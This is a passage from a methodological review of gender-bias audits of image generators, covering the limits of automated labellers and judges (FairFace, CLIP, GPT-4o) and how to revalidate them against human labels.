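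Methods that reduce bias can also change the images. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön assigned a gender to each person in a group picture and steered the generator towards it. In a test with 445 pictures, FairFace's labels matched the assigned gender about 81% of the time, compared with 99.7% for their reference faces. Failed steering probably explains most of the difference. But partly steered faces may also be harder to label, in which case the accuracy measured on the reference faces would overstate FairFace's accuracy on them.

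### Reference images that are too easy

Reference images whose prompts name the attribute may be easier to label than images from neutral prompts. A generator given the word "female" may add long hair, make-up or other conventional signs. With a neutral prompt, it can draw a woman with short hair and a helmet, or someone seen from behind.

Filtering and simple prompts can make such sets even easier. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's reference faces had all passed a face detector, and their example prompt names no occupation. Their audit, however, covered 30 occupations, and some of its prompts asked for people "at work". Guards and cooks at work may wear caps or face away from the camera.

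Existing evidence doesn't establish how large this effect is. DeepFace did slightly better on Gupta and Brown's 50 images than on those reference faces, and nearly all of the 50 came from prompts that named no gender. But the generators differ, and 50 images are too few for a firm comparison. The hospital images also suggest that some generators produce people whose gender is very clear even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

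An auditor can test for the effect with four steps:

1. Use one generator and one list of occupations, and produce images from both neutral prompts and prompts that name a gender.
2. Have people label all the images without seeing the prompts, with "unclear" as an option.
3. Compare the share of unclear images under the two kinds of prompt.
4. Compare the labelling model's class accuracies on the clear images, separately for men and women.

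Detecting a drop in accuracy from 98% to 93% takes about 270 images of women from each kind of prompt. A drop of this size is worth finding because it can make a correction useless. If accuracy on neutral images is 93% for women and 98% for men, a set that is half women will be measured as 47.5% women. An auditor who corrects this figure using 98% for both groups, taken from the easier images, gets 47.4%, which looks validated but is no closer to the true 50%.

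### Replacing people with a vision-language model

If reference labels are needed so often, a vision-language model could supply them instead of people. The main argument for this is scale. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used five generators to produce 3.2 million images of everyday activities, places, objects and occupations. They detected about 5.7 million people in these images and had the vision-language model InternVL2-8B label each one. At five seconds per detected person, the same work would take human labellers almost 7,900 hours.

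Models' labels can also closely match people's on visible attributes. InternVL2-8B matched the human label on 228 of 229 photographs from VisoGender. In the *EquiSteer* check, GPT-4o came close to human annotators even on race.

Girrbach and colleagues rely on a validation done on photographs, so their results depend on the constant-error assumption. Their largest differences would remain even if that assumption were only roughly true. They found about 3% women in images of mowing and 88% in images of baby care, and no plausible change in accuracy could produce that gap. Their figure of about 55% women in images of shops is less secure, because a balanced set would give the same figure if the model mislabelled 10% of the men and none of the women. The VisoGender result makes such an error rate unlikely for photographs, but it doesn't cover generated images of shoppers.

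Checking a labelling model also takes far fewer labels than running the whole audit. *Beyond the Prompt* used images labelled by hand, so a research team can produce several thousand human labels.

### Metrics that give typical images higher scores

Model judges may be least reliable on images that depart from a stereotype. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether metrics give higher scores to typical images than to correct ones. Each test item pairs a text with two images. One matches the text but shows an unusual example of its subject, while the other shows a typical example but gets a detail wrong. For a text about an animal beside exactly two bamboo stalks, the correct image might show a penguin with two stalks and the wrong one a robin with three.

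The benchmark covers animals, objects and people. Its typical images of people combine a socially privileged group with a favourable trait, as in a wealthy American, or a disadvantaged group with an unfavourable one. The generator FLUX.1-schnell produced 31,375 image pairs, and a vision-language model filtered out images that did not match their own prompts. Roy and colleagues then tested the metrics on 1,000 items. A metric failed an item if it scored the wrong image at least as high as the correct one.

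| Metric | How it works | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity between image and text | 71.6% |
| PickScore | Model trained on human preferences | 70.2% |
| VQAScore | Model answers whether the image fits the text | Over 45% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | Over 45% |
| ProtoScore | The researchers' own metric, trained on such pairs | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | Model judge | 24.1% |

Five annotators also scored 300 combinations of image and text, and they consistently preferred the correct images.

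A metric that responded to neither the wrong detail nor how typical the subject was would fail about half the time, so the rates near 70% are good evidence that metrics favour typical images. A rate of 45% could just mean that a metric misses details such as the number of bamboo stalks. Ties also count as failures, and GPT-5's failures on animals and objects were all ties, because the wrong image's average lead in those cases was zero. Testing reversed pairs, in which the correct image is typical and the wrong one is unusual, would distinguish a preference for typical images from difficulty with details.

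Roy and colleagues tested how well an image matches a text, not whether a model labels gender or race correctly. Their result still matters for CLIP-based labels, which also come from comparing an image with text. If the typical nurse in CLIP's training data is a woman, CLIP might score a picture of a male nurse too high for "a photo of a woman". A reference set with enough male nurses would show how often this happens.

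A judge's accuracy can also change with the mix of easy and hard cases. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose the better of two answers to a question about a picture, and they tended to choose the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Such misleading cases made up 32% of one benchmark, where GPT-4o was 66% accurate. The reported gap between its accuracy on the two types of case implies about 85% on ordinary cases and 26% on misleading ones. When half the cases were misleading, the same models' accuracy fell to around 55%.

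The same arithmetic applies to labelling people, though that study didn't involve it. Suppose a labelling model is 99% accurate on people who fit an occupational stereotype and 85% accurate on those who don't. Its overall accuracy is 97.6% when 10% of the images go against the stereotype, and 92% when half do. A method that reduces bias therefore makes the labels less accurate, because it produces more images that go against the stereotype.

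### Judges that respond to superficial changes

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to what a picture shows. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight vision-language models rate how well 500 generated images followed their instructions. There were 100 images each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. The researchers then edited the images in ways that didn't make them follow the instructions any better, such as raising the brightness, adding a black border, drawing boxes around objects or writing the instruction on the picture.

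Writing the instruction on pictures of animals raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average rating from 0.83 to 1.74. Drawing boxes around objects in indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average from 1.14 to 2.05. Subtler edits had smaller effects. Brightening pictures of people raised GPT-4.1's average from 1.65 to 1.72 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.14 to 1.12. A filter that made faces more conventionally attractive raised the ratings given by four models and lowered those given by the other four.

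Hwang and colleagues also found that edits raised GPT-4o's average rating in 68% of combinations of edit and domain. Random variation alone would raise about half, so the size of the largest changes is better evidence than this percentage. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes did not solve the problem. The brightness edit raised its ratings by 5.9% with the standard prompt and by 6.2% with that instruction.

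Most image generators don't write the prompt on the picture, so the most dramatic results matter little for an ordinary audit. Brightness and framing differ between generators, and a judge that responds to them could create a small difference in stereotype ratings. The choice of judge matters much more. On the same unedited pictures of people, the average rating ranged from 0.67 for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 3.57 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. An auditor who changed judges between two audits could mistake such a difference for a change in the generator.

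### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön treated agreement among their three labelling models as an independent check, but it is one only if the models make different mistakes. If two models are each 90% accurate at choosing between "man" and "woman" and make the same mistakes, they agree on every image but are both wrong on 10% of them.

| Mistakes | How often the models agree | Accuracy when they agree |
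|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.81 / 0.82 = 98.8% |
| Identical | 100% | 90% |

The models agree more often in the second case, but their agreement provides no extra evidence that a label is right. Models can share mistakes because they learned from similar images on the web or contain the same image encoder. For example, all four models labelled at least 88% of the faceless hairdressers male, so any two must have agreed on at least 76% of the images, although people could see no sign of gender. The two judges in IMPLICIT-Bench likewise agreed with each other, but not with people, about the woman with hunting trophies.

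Images that models label differently are more informative than images they label the same way, because at least one label must be wrong or the image must be ambiguous. An auditor can send these images to people first. The human check should also include a random sample of images that the models label the same way, since mistakes shared by all the models appear only there.

### When to collect new human labels

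Four kinds of change can make an old validation unreliable.

| Change | What may be different | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New generator or version | Style, resolution and the share of unclear images | Have people label a sample of its output from the audit's own prompts |
| New prompts or a bias-reduction method | Clothing, settings and the share of people who don't fit a stereotype | Label images from each occupation or setting that the audit compares |
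| New judge version, or new wording of its question | All class accuracies and the use of "unclear" | Run the judge on the existing labelled images, then label a small new sample that can't have been in its training data |
| New target population or audience | The groups to count, or how viewers perceive them | Add reference images for each new group, or recruit labellers from the new audience |

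A small check can show whether the labelling model needs to be revalidated. Suppose the model was 95% accurate for women on the old images. The auditor has people identify 100 women in the new images and decides to revalidate if the model mislabels ten or more. If the model is still 95% accurate, it will make that many errors about 3% of the time. If its accuracy has fallen to 85%, it will do so about 94% of the time. A fall to 92% would usually go unnoticed, so an audit of small differences needs more labels. The auditor should run the same check for men and compare the share of unclear images.

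### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies test only parts of the assumption that error stays constant. Wei and colleagues varied the generator and the emotion, but specified the gender in every validation prompt. The attractiveness study covered 25 generators, but had few images from most of them. A decisive experiment would vary the generator, the occupation and the type of prompt together.

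One validation study could use five generators, ten occupations, and both neutral prompts and prompts that name a gender. With 100 images of men and 100 of women for each combination, it would need 20,000 clear images, somewhat more than *Beyond the Prompt* labelled. The occupations should include some with helmets or masks. Neutral prompts for each occupation should also produce both men and women, because finding 100 women in a set that is 2% female would take 5,000 images. People would label every image, including unclear ones, without seeing the prompts. Any number of labelling models could then be tested on the same images without more human labelling.

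The main test would leave out one generator at a time. The researchers would measure class accuracies on the other four, use them to correct the shares for the fifth, and compare the results with the human labels. They would then do the same for each occupation, and use accuracies from prompts that name a gender to correct the results from neutral prompts. Some of the variation in accuracy would come from sampling alone, and the analysis has to subtract it. Even if the accuracy for women were 95% everywhere, samples of 100 women would give accuracies with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

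Before starting, the researchers should fix an acceptable error, such as 2 percentage points in the share of women. If the corrected shares stay within that error for new generators but not for new occupations, auditors could reuse a validation for a new generator but would need human labels for each new occupation. If accuracies measured on images from prompts that name a gender do not hold for neutral prompts, such images should no longer count as validation for neutral audits. If the corrections fail everywhere, each audit needs prediction-powered inference with its own random sample of human labels.
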